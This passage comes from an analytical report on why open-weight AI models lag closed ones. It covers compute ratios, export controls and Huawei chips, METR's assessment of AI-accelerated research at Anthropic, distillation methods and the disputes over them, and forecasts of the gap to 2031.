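A constant ratio therefore gives a constant lag, however fast the absolute difference in compute grows. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at nine to one. With g = 5 and s = 6, that implies a lag of

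ln(9) / ln(30) ≈ 0.65 years

or about eight months. At 15 ECI points a year, the score gap would be about 10 points. Without counting ties, Epoch AI found a lag of six months and a gap of 8 points, so open models have done somewhat better than this simple model predicts. The nine-to-one ratio covers two whole countries, and the ratio between individual training runs seems to be larger, which makes the open developers' results more impressive.

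The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it grows slowly. Each extra month of lag requires the closed developers' relative advantage to rise by about a third. Doubling the lag from eight months to sixteen would take an advantage of 81 to one.

### Chips

The compute ratio could rise because American export controls restrict the chips and chipmaking equipment that Chinese developers can buy. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power its computers could use by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings.

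They found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in operation and 8,000 of an older type. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips have about 2.5 times that of an H100. The site therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the site.

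Horinger is still large enough to train a strong model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent, the whole site could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in two days and GPT-5's in about 24 days. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly a year there, compared with about 26 days at Colossus 2. So the shortage may matter more for the next generation of models than for those of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both hold, the largest site will have about 35 times Horinger's capacity by early 2028. If training runs grew in the same proportion, the lag would lengthen by about three months. American companies seem to have the money to keep expanding. In June, Epoch AI's *The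 Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia and probably won't catch up by 2030. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a chip busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Multiplying the 2026 figures gives Nvidia more than 200 times Huawei's output, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 25 times, so the size of the shortfall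 is very uncertain.

Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next-generation model, at a time when DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware.

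Chinese developers can rent chips abroad as well as use data centres in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. This access depends on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and strictly enforcing limits on chips and computing, but considers a middle path more likely.

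Publishing weights also eases the shortage, because when other companies run a developer's models on their own machines, the developer can keep more of its chips for training. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage helps Chinese models spread.

Chip shortages would be a weaker explanation for the closed lead if American companies led the open-weight field. Amazon faces no export controls, yet its Ergo is further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon or another American company published the weights of a model trained at the largest scale, Chinese chip shortages would no longer limit the best open-weight model.

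### How faster research could compound

Computing power could matter more as AI does more of the research. If a model helps researchers write code and run experiments, they finish the next model sooner, and the next model helps them more. A closed developer can use its best model internally as soon as it works, while open developers can use that model only after its release.

AI has to speed up researchers a lot to speed up overall progress much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, explains why. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so that their product grows 30-fold. Doubling the pace would mean growing 900-fold a year (30 × 30). If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow 180-fold,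 which is about 2.9 times the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, or about eightfold. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

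Better models supply more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find. If the supply of labour grows faster than the amount needed, progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, it settles at a new rate or slows.

Parrack argues that a compute advantage increasingly becomes a research advantage as AI improves, because more compute lets a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Under Cotra's formula, if two countries have equally many human researchers and one has nine times the compute for experiments, that country's methods improve three times as fast (√9). If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to compute, they improve nine times as fast. That would remove much of the benefit Chinese developers get from their abundant talent, unless they could copy the new methods quickly.

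The effect of AI-assisted research on the lag and the score gap depends on how soon open developers get the same help. If they are six months behind and get the same speed-up six months later, perhaps by using newly released closed models, only the score gap grows. If they never get it, the lag eventually grows too.

An Interconnects essay from early 2026 calls claims that self-improving AI will give closed developers an unassailable advantage "overblown" and predicts fast progress across the whole field. The essay predates the strongest evidence of faster research at a closed developer.

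### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

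The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Either way, a doubling of speed at Anthropic does not mean that the leading closed-model developers as a whole have doubled theirs.

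METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that requires judgement about what to try may have sped up less.

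Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the missing evidence includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing too. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, secrecy helps to preserve a lead, because rivals have to rediscover what Anthropic knows.

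Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

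Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress achieved before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase. The company can meet it by observing such a rate or by expecting one. In early November, it warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A company selling shares has a reason to sound optimistic about its technology, so METR's assessment is better evidence than the filing.

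### Models that developers hold back

The acceleration is harder to see in public models alone. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain those models. He thinks adding Anthropic's internal models rules out that explanation. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When a closed developer finishes a better model without releasing it, the true gap between closed and open models widens but the public gap stays the same. Suppose the best public closed model scores 166, the best open-weight model scores 158, and a closed developer has an internal model that scores 176. The public gap is 8 points and the true gap is 18. If an open model then reaches 162 before the internal model is released, the public gap halves to 4 points, while the true gap is still 14. The public lag can shorten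 in the same way, so open models could appear to be catching up while closed developers are holding more back.

Developers may delay a release because they need time for safety testing or lack the chips to serve a large model to everyone. According to Interconnects, closed developers will likely offer their best models through APIs later and later, partly to save computing capacity and partly to make the models harder to copy. Meanwhile, a developer can use the unreleased model to build its successor, which could eventually widen the gap between publicly available closed and open models too.

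Open developers can also have stronger models than they have published, so the true gap is between the best unreleased models on each side. METR's work at Anthropic gives outsiders a partial view of one closed developer's internal progress, but outsiders have no comparable assessment of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

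## How open developers catch up

Open developers have matched closed models with so little computing power that better methods alone don't seem to explain it. They get help from distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), published research, staff who change employers, and training tasks that suppliers resell. Closed developers can restrict some of this help, which might put open models a few months further behind. Open models could fall much further behind if the strongest open developers stopped publishing their weights.

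### How distillation works

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes one case in full. The teacher was Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

1. Create the prompts. Gemini explored six test websites, including a shop and a forum, in the roles of 250 invented users. It proposed 3,000 tasks and noted what a correct result would look like.
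2. Collect the teacher's work. Gemini attempted each task without seeing those notes, and the researchers saved its written reasoning and its actions.
3. Filter it. Gemini, now acting as a judge, compared each attempt with the notes. The researchers kept the 2,322 attempts that it judged successful.
4. Train the student. It learned to predict the teacher's reasoning and next action at each of 16,353 steps.

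The table shows success rates in percent. The last column is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that the training closed.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on the training websites | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| Short tasks in unfamiliar office software | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| Longer tasks in the same office software | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |

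The student learned something general, since it improved in software it had never seen. It remained far behind on longer tasks, partly because it is small. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 18.9% on those tasks without this training.

The teacher model's quality mattered more than the amount of data. A weaker teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 22,707 steps, but models trained on them did substantially worse.

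### What the student learns

Training a model on another model's written reasoning can improve it far more than training on answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight Llama model solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on only questions and answers. After training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, it solved 52% to 55%. The gain was smaller on a harder test, where the worked solutions raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

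Some kinds of distillation also transfer skills more easily than facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) trained two teachers from the same 4-billion-parameter model, one on recent facts and one on competition mathematics. Each teacher then taught a copy of the original model. The mathematics student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%. The other student's score on recent facts fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6%.

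In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and the training compares its probability for each possible next token, S, with the teacher's, T. There are two common ways to measure the difference, each summed over all possible tokens:

reverse = Σ S × ln(S / T)

forward = Σ T × ln(T / S)

Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. That token adds about 6.1 to the forward measure and almost nothing to the reverse one, so the reverse measure hardly pushes the student towards it. Tang and Yang's main experiments used the reverse measure. When they switched to the forward one in a test with invented facts, one student's recall rose from 11% to 54% and another's from 33% to 94%.

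Closed models don't give users the probabilities this method needs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. Developers instead train on text the closed model wrote, which approximates the forward measure. Facts can pass to the new model this way, but only if the developer asks the closed model about them.

Having the original documents still helps. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation during mid-training improved a small student model's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. The teacher tended to be least certain about the facts the student still lacked. Using the teacher where it was confident and the original text elsewhere gave a better balance.

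Imitation also works less well on long tasks. A model trained only on another model's successful work gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If it makes a fatal error in 1% of steps, it finishes 93% of seven-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that distilled models can therefore approach a leader's benchmark scores without matching its ability to recover from mistakes. That may be one reason open models do well on some public tests but trail by 52 points on Amazon's very long tasks.

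Student models do better if they also train on their own attempts. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model while it attempted long tasks. It succeeded without help 59.8% of the time after training on its own attempts, compared with 55.4% after imitating the stronger model's responses and 52.1% after learning only from its own unaided successes.

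### The dispute over how much it matters

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA, took up the complaint, naming those four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accuse Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also say that DeepSeek's widely cited training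 cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique. The US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful in research (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*), but they object to companies extracting restricted capabilities on an industrial scale.

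A US official told Reuters in November that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The amount of text collected from a closed model does not settle how much it helps an open developer. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of demonstrations. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which Interconnects expects had a negligible effect. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes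 that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model.

Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation could save a developer several times the compute, but probably not ten times. If the saving is threefold, compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, then distillation shortens the lag by

ln(3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.32 years

or about four months. That equals about 5 ECI points at the frontier's recent pace. The true effect is probably smaller. With the same growth rates, a threefold saving would explain nearly all of Kimi K2.5's unexplained efficiency, leaving little room for better data or tuning to public tests.

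Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the effect of distillation is shrinking. Developers mainly use it to give a model a start in a new field, with up to about a million demonstrations. The model then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning, in which it has to produce its own attempts, and this stage now contributes more of the final performance. Lambert also thinks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too early to have learned much from Claude Fable 5.

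The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models typically gained more from teachers that shared their origin than from others. Developers can therefore get part of the benefit by distilling their own specialised models.

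Z.ai's experience with its latest flagship suggests that the company can keep improving its models with less distillation, but more slowly. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. This evidence is thin because it rests on one anonymous account of one model.

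Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have more data of their own. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all independent and all publish strong models, so a crackdown on distillation could set back open-weight models more than Chinese AI as a whole.

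### What closed developers can do about it

Closed developers hide much of their models' reasoning. The results on school mathematics suggest that this reasoning is the most useful part to copy. Closed developers also slow down or block accounts that seem to be collecting training data. In April the White House said it would share intelligence about such data-collection campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

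The September advisory also suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

A developer could go further and offer its best models only inside its own products or only to selected customers. Interconnects predicts that no leading developer will risk giving up its API soon, because customers depend on it. As long as customers can see a model's useful work, someone can train on it, so these measures will likely slow distillation and make it more expensive but not end it.

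### Published methods, staff and resold tasks

Developers can copy the ideas behind a closed model even without its outputs. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the model that began each period of progress. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of software agents. They say the time has halved with each period, but they count only three periods, and the result depends on which starting model they choose. For example, GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, the best closed model on their tests at the start of the agent period.

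Copying a new method takes time even if an open developer understands it on the day a closed model comes out. The open developer might still need three months to train a model with it, while the closed developer keeps working. The method also has to be clear from public information. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months despite limited information.

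Ideas flow both ways between open and closed developers, which limits how much they help open developers catch up. Closed developers can use anything in DeepSeek's papers. Some researchers take their knowledge to smaller companies, but others move the opposite way. Early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice that at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Open developers may gain more from one another. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes many Chinese laboratories building on their peers' published innovations, which spreads breakthroughs quickly among them.

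Training tasks spread through sales. Lambert says that a few leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. This suits both the seller, who has already covered the cost of building them, and the followers, whose weaker models can still learn from tasks the leaders have outgrown. A leading developer can pay extra for exclusive use, but would have to do so for many environments to hold back followers as a group.

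Lambert thinks the focus on distillation obscures this trade, because the ways to catch up keep changing. Much of the improvement after pretraining used to come from imitating answers, but training environments now matter more. He expects open developers to struggle more in fields such as accounting and law, where the data needed to create tasks is more private.

### Whether the benefits of enterprise data would spread

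A closed developer can keep exclusive access to a company's records, but it can't fully hide what its model learned from them. Suppose a model trained on an airline's records gets better at tracing a fault through tickets, chats and code. Anyone who gives the model a similar problem can see how it uses that skill, and an open developer could collect these examples to train its own model. Lù and Reddy trained a model to imitate a closed one in this way, and it improved by 18 points on short tasks in unfamiliar office software.

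The facts in the records should spread much less. Outsiders would have to know what to ask, and a developer that respects its agreements would train its model not to reveal private details. Most of these facts are also useless to other companies. For example, an old flight schedule is less useful than knowing how to reorganise a schedule after a storm.

An exclusive archive is most likely to give a lasting advantage on long office tasks. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, distillation closed only 19% of the gap on those tasks. Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of distillation today, especially prompts that come with carefully designed environments. Company records contain realistic prompts and the surrounding details, which an open developer doesn't get from a closed model's answers.

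However, an open developer may not need the same records. Brokers can sell similar archives to several buyers, and one bankrupt company's support tickets resemble another's. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* says Alibaba and Tencent have private data comparable to that of American technology companies. Exclusive records would therefore probably delay open developers on office work by more than the usual few months, but not prevent them from catching up. The score gap on long tasks would widen more than the gap on general tests.

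### Why developers publish weights

American limits on chip exports are one reason Chinese companies chose to publish weights, according to DW. Publishing also gets outside researchers to study and improve the model. Lambert notes that researchers in the US and China once worked mainly on Meta's Llama models and now work mainly on Alibaba's Qwen, and that such work can benefit the original developer even when researchers don't report back to it.

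Governments have reasons to encourage this. A US congressional advisory body warned in March 2026 that open models give China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026). Lambert expects other wealthy countries to turn to open models because they are the only realistic first step towards AI that a country controls itself.

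Publishing a model's weights mainly costs the developer revenue, because any hosting company can then sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Fireworks, one such company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A developer gives up more revenue by publishing a model close to the frontier, since customers would pay more to use it. Closing the gap could therefore make open developers less willing to publish.

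Companies have shifted both towards and away from open releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024. By April 2026 Meta reportedly intended to keep its next flagship closed and offer open versions "eventually", and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was leaning further towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, had opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

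American developers have partly filled the space that Meta left. Their models include Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. According to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself but began its later training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' text for such training, so an American company that follows their terms may find it easier to train on text from a Chinese model than from an American one.

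### What could stop them

The US government has mainly restricted what Chinese developers need for training. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If each release were as close to the frontier as before and no other developer filled the longer gaps between releases, the average lag would rise by about three months, because the best open-weight model would be older on average. Moonshot's models would probably also be weaker at release, which would add to the lag.

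Restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States would have a less direct effect. People elsewhere could still download them, so the lag and the score gap would stay the same at first. But the developers would lose American customers and some of the influence that makes publishing their models worthwhile. If the restriction also covered training on the models' outputs, American companies that do this would lose a source of data.

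The gap between open and closed models can also widen without any technical setback. If Chinese developers kept their next models closed and Amazon's later releases stayed as far behind as Ergo, the lag at release would grow from about two months to nearly six by Raschka's count. Chinese laboratories could still be as close to the frontier as ever, but outsiders couldn't download their new models.

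## Forecasts of the gap up to 2031

Forecasters disagree about whether open models will catch up, stay a few months behind or fall much further back. Among the forecasts that can already be checked, those that extrapolated to a sharp change in either direction were wrong on the usual benchmarks, which supports the view that open models will stay a few months behind. Few forecasts reach 2030, and those mostly reflect the opinions of a handful of people.

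### Forecasts that have come due

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models over the next couple of years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 essay about the neglect of open models in such scenarios, quotes his argument that almost all progress in methods was happening at the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing it.

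Two years later, neither the lag nor the score gap had changed much. Epoch AI found that they averaged about three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, and its study of early 2026 found four months and 8 points. Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, but the lag has since returned to its usual range. Aschenbrenner was right that closed developers would keep their methods secret, but he seems to have underestimated how much open developers would invent, publish and copy.

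The 2025 essay already described his prediction as failing, because Epoch AI then estimated that open models were only about a year behind. Epoch AI's later index gives a much shorter average lag for an overlapping period, so much of the apparent fall from a year to three months comes from a change of method. Extending a trend line through those two figures would have led to a forecast that open models would overtake closed ones almost immediately.

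In June 2026, Jamie Dborin of Doubleword, which sells services for running open-weight models, drew such a line using only Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and his line reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same firm's Progress Index. Because the indexes differ, 93 days is not an exact measure of the forecast's error. But yaroslavvb had found a lag of 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index in June, so the lag may have barely changed in the six months when Dborin had forecast it would fall to zero.

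Dborin didn't trust the line either. He repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months, which proved a much better forecast. Most of the catching up had happened in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. The coding lag could fall by only another month or two, so the line could reach zero only if the lags on the other benchmarks began to shrink.

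The early part of such a line is also unreliable. The Intelligence Index uses today's hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on them that their ranking is noisy.

Forecasts that open models would reach a fixed level have done better. In Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, 63 forecasters gave a 99% chance that this would happen before 2027, and it did. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an 86% chance in *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, which closes at the end of 2026. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April on SemiAnalysis's tests. These questions are easy because the target is fixed while open models improve.

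Matching the current frontier is harder, and it is also harder to tell whether a model has done so. In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

### Why Lambert expects closed models to pull ahead

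Nathan Lambert has become more confident that closed models will widen their lead over open ones. Early in 2026, he told Turing Post that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind, or perhaps slightly more. By mid-2026, he wrote in Interconnects that he expected American closed developers to "clearly draw ahead".

He expects Chinese open developers to have trouble raising money, possibly from late 2026, and thinks the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. On that timetable, weaker releases should start to appear between about March and September 2027, so people can check this part of his forecast soonest. Releases up to November 2026 show no general slowdown.

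He also thinks reinforcement learning has made it more important to have customers who use a model for real work. Closed developers can learn from what people do in products such as Claude Code and Codex. He calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate.

The fields developers want to enter next, such as law, accounting and medicine, should add to that advantage. Many of the tasks used to train models to program came from public code, but law firms, accountants and hospitals keep most of their equivalent material private. If Lambert is right about this, the score gap will widen first in those fields, and the ECI might barely reflect it.

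The weakest part of the forecast is the inference that laboratories with fewer resources will fall further behind. Lambert told Turing Post that Chinese laboratories have comparable talent but much less computing power and less money to buy data. But a constant disadvantage produces only a constant lag, so the disadvantage would have to grow for the gap to widen. His estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag was also somewhat high for general benchmarks, although it fits the results on private tests fairly well.

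Lambert told Turing Post that there was no reason to think open models would catch up. He was then working at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the fully open Olmo models, so he had no obvious interest in making open models look weak.

### Catching up faster in each era

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. An era starts when a closed developer releases a model that can do a new kind of work. Other developers then work out how the first one did it, build the same ability into their own models and close the gap.

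The researchers compared models only on tests from the models' own era. They chose the tests by popularity and personal taste, and ran most of them themselves. For each era they set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it and gave the tests equal weight. They picked the leading models by what they took to be expert consensus, and tested more than one where people disagreed.

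| Era | Examples of tests | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022 to 2024 | School mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024 to 2025 | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents, since late 2025 | Terminal work, web research, software projects | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

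The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Llama 3.1 405B surpassed GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 86 to its 75.7, and an open model that SemiAnalysis left out may have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner.

Other reasonable choices of model and benchmark give a weaker trend. If the early era starts with GPT-4 and is measured on Epoch AI's index, the catch-up time is 14 months. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The catch-up times are then 14, 8.5 and 6 months. Extending this trend gives about four months for the next era, compared with 2.4 months if the time halves again.

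Three eras are too few to support a forecast for 2031. The reasoning and agent eras began 14 months apart. At that rate, five more eras would start before the end of 2031. If the catch-up time halved with each one, it would fall to less than five days, which is shorter than the time it takes to train a large model.

The tests chosen for the agent era probably favour open models as well. They include DeepSWE and a version of Terminal-Bench, two public software tests on which open models are close to closed ones, but leave out the very long private tasks on which open models are far behind. Cloutier and colleagues recognise the limits of their scores. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

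The idea of a cycle may be more useful than the halving. Tunguz (2026), an investor, sees a similar pattern in people's votes on the Chatbot Arena website. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023, the two sides were about even for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1's release, and then closed models moved ahead again. If this continues, the result in December 2031 will depend partly on timing, because open models would look much worse a month after a closed breakthrough than a month before one.

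### Whether open and closed models will converge

Some people expect open and closed models to become more alike as both approach perfect scores. A better model offers no gain on a task that an existing one always does correctly. In the formula for the score gap, this means the frontier's speed falls towards zero, which closes the gap however long the lag is.

Results on graduate-level science questions seem to fit this view. The Manifold question *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* is whether the best open model will be within seven percentage points of the best closed one at the end of 2026. When it opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1%, a gap of 8.3 points. In CAISI's tests in April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on graduate-level science questions and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90%, a gap of 6 points.

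The ratio of wrong answers, however, suggests that the gap grew. Llama made 1.2 times as many mistakes as Claude, while V4 Pro made 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.5. On a scale based on the odds of success, like the one CAISI uses, the gap almost tripled. Scores on a test with a maximum can therefore converge while the stronger model becomes relatively more reliable.

That extra reliability matters most on long tasks. A model that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps completes 37% of hundred-step tasks, while a model that makes one on 0.1% of steps completes 90%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

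Open models could more plausibly catch up in simple uses. Lambert told Turing Post that they would "definitely" become good enough for everyday chat, but potentially not for coding agents. In an Interconnects essay, he writes that if models reached a ceiling, closed developers would compete on speed and efficiency instead.

The same essay predicts that open developers will eventually stop trying to match closed models on general indices and build cheaper models for particular jobs. Both the lag and the score gap would then grow, even if open models were gaining customers.

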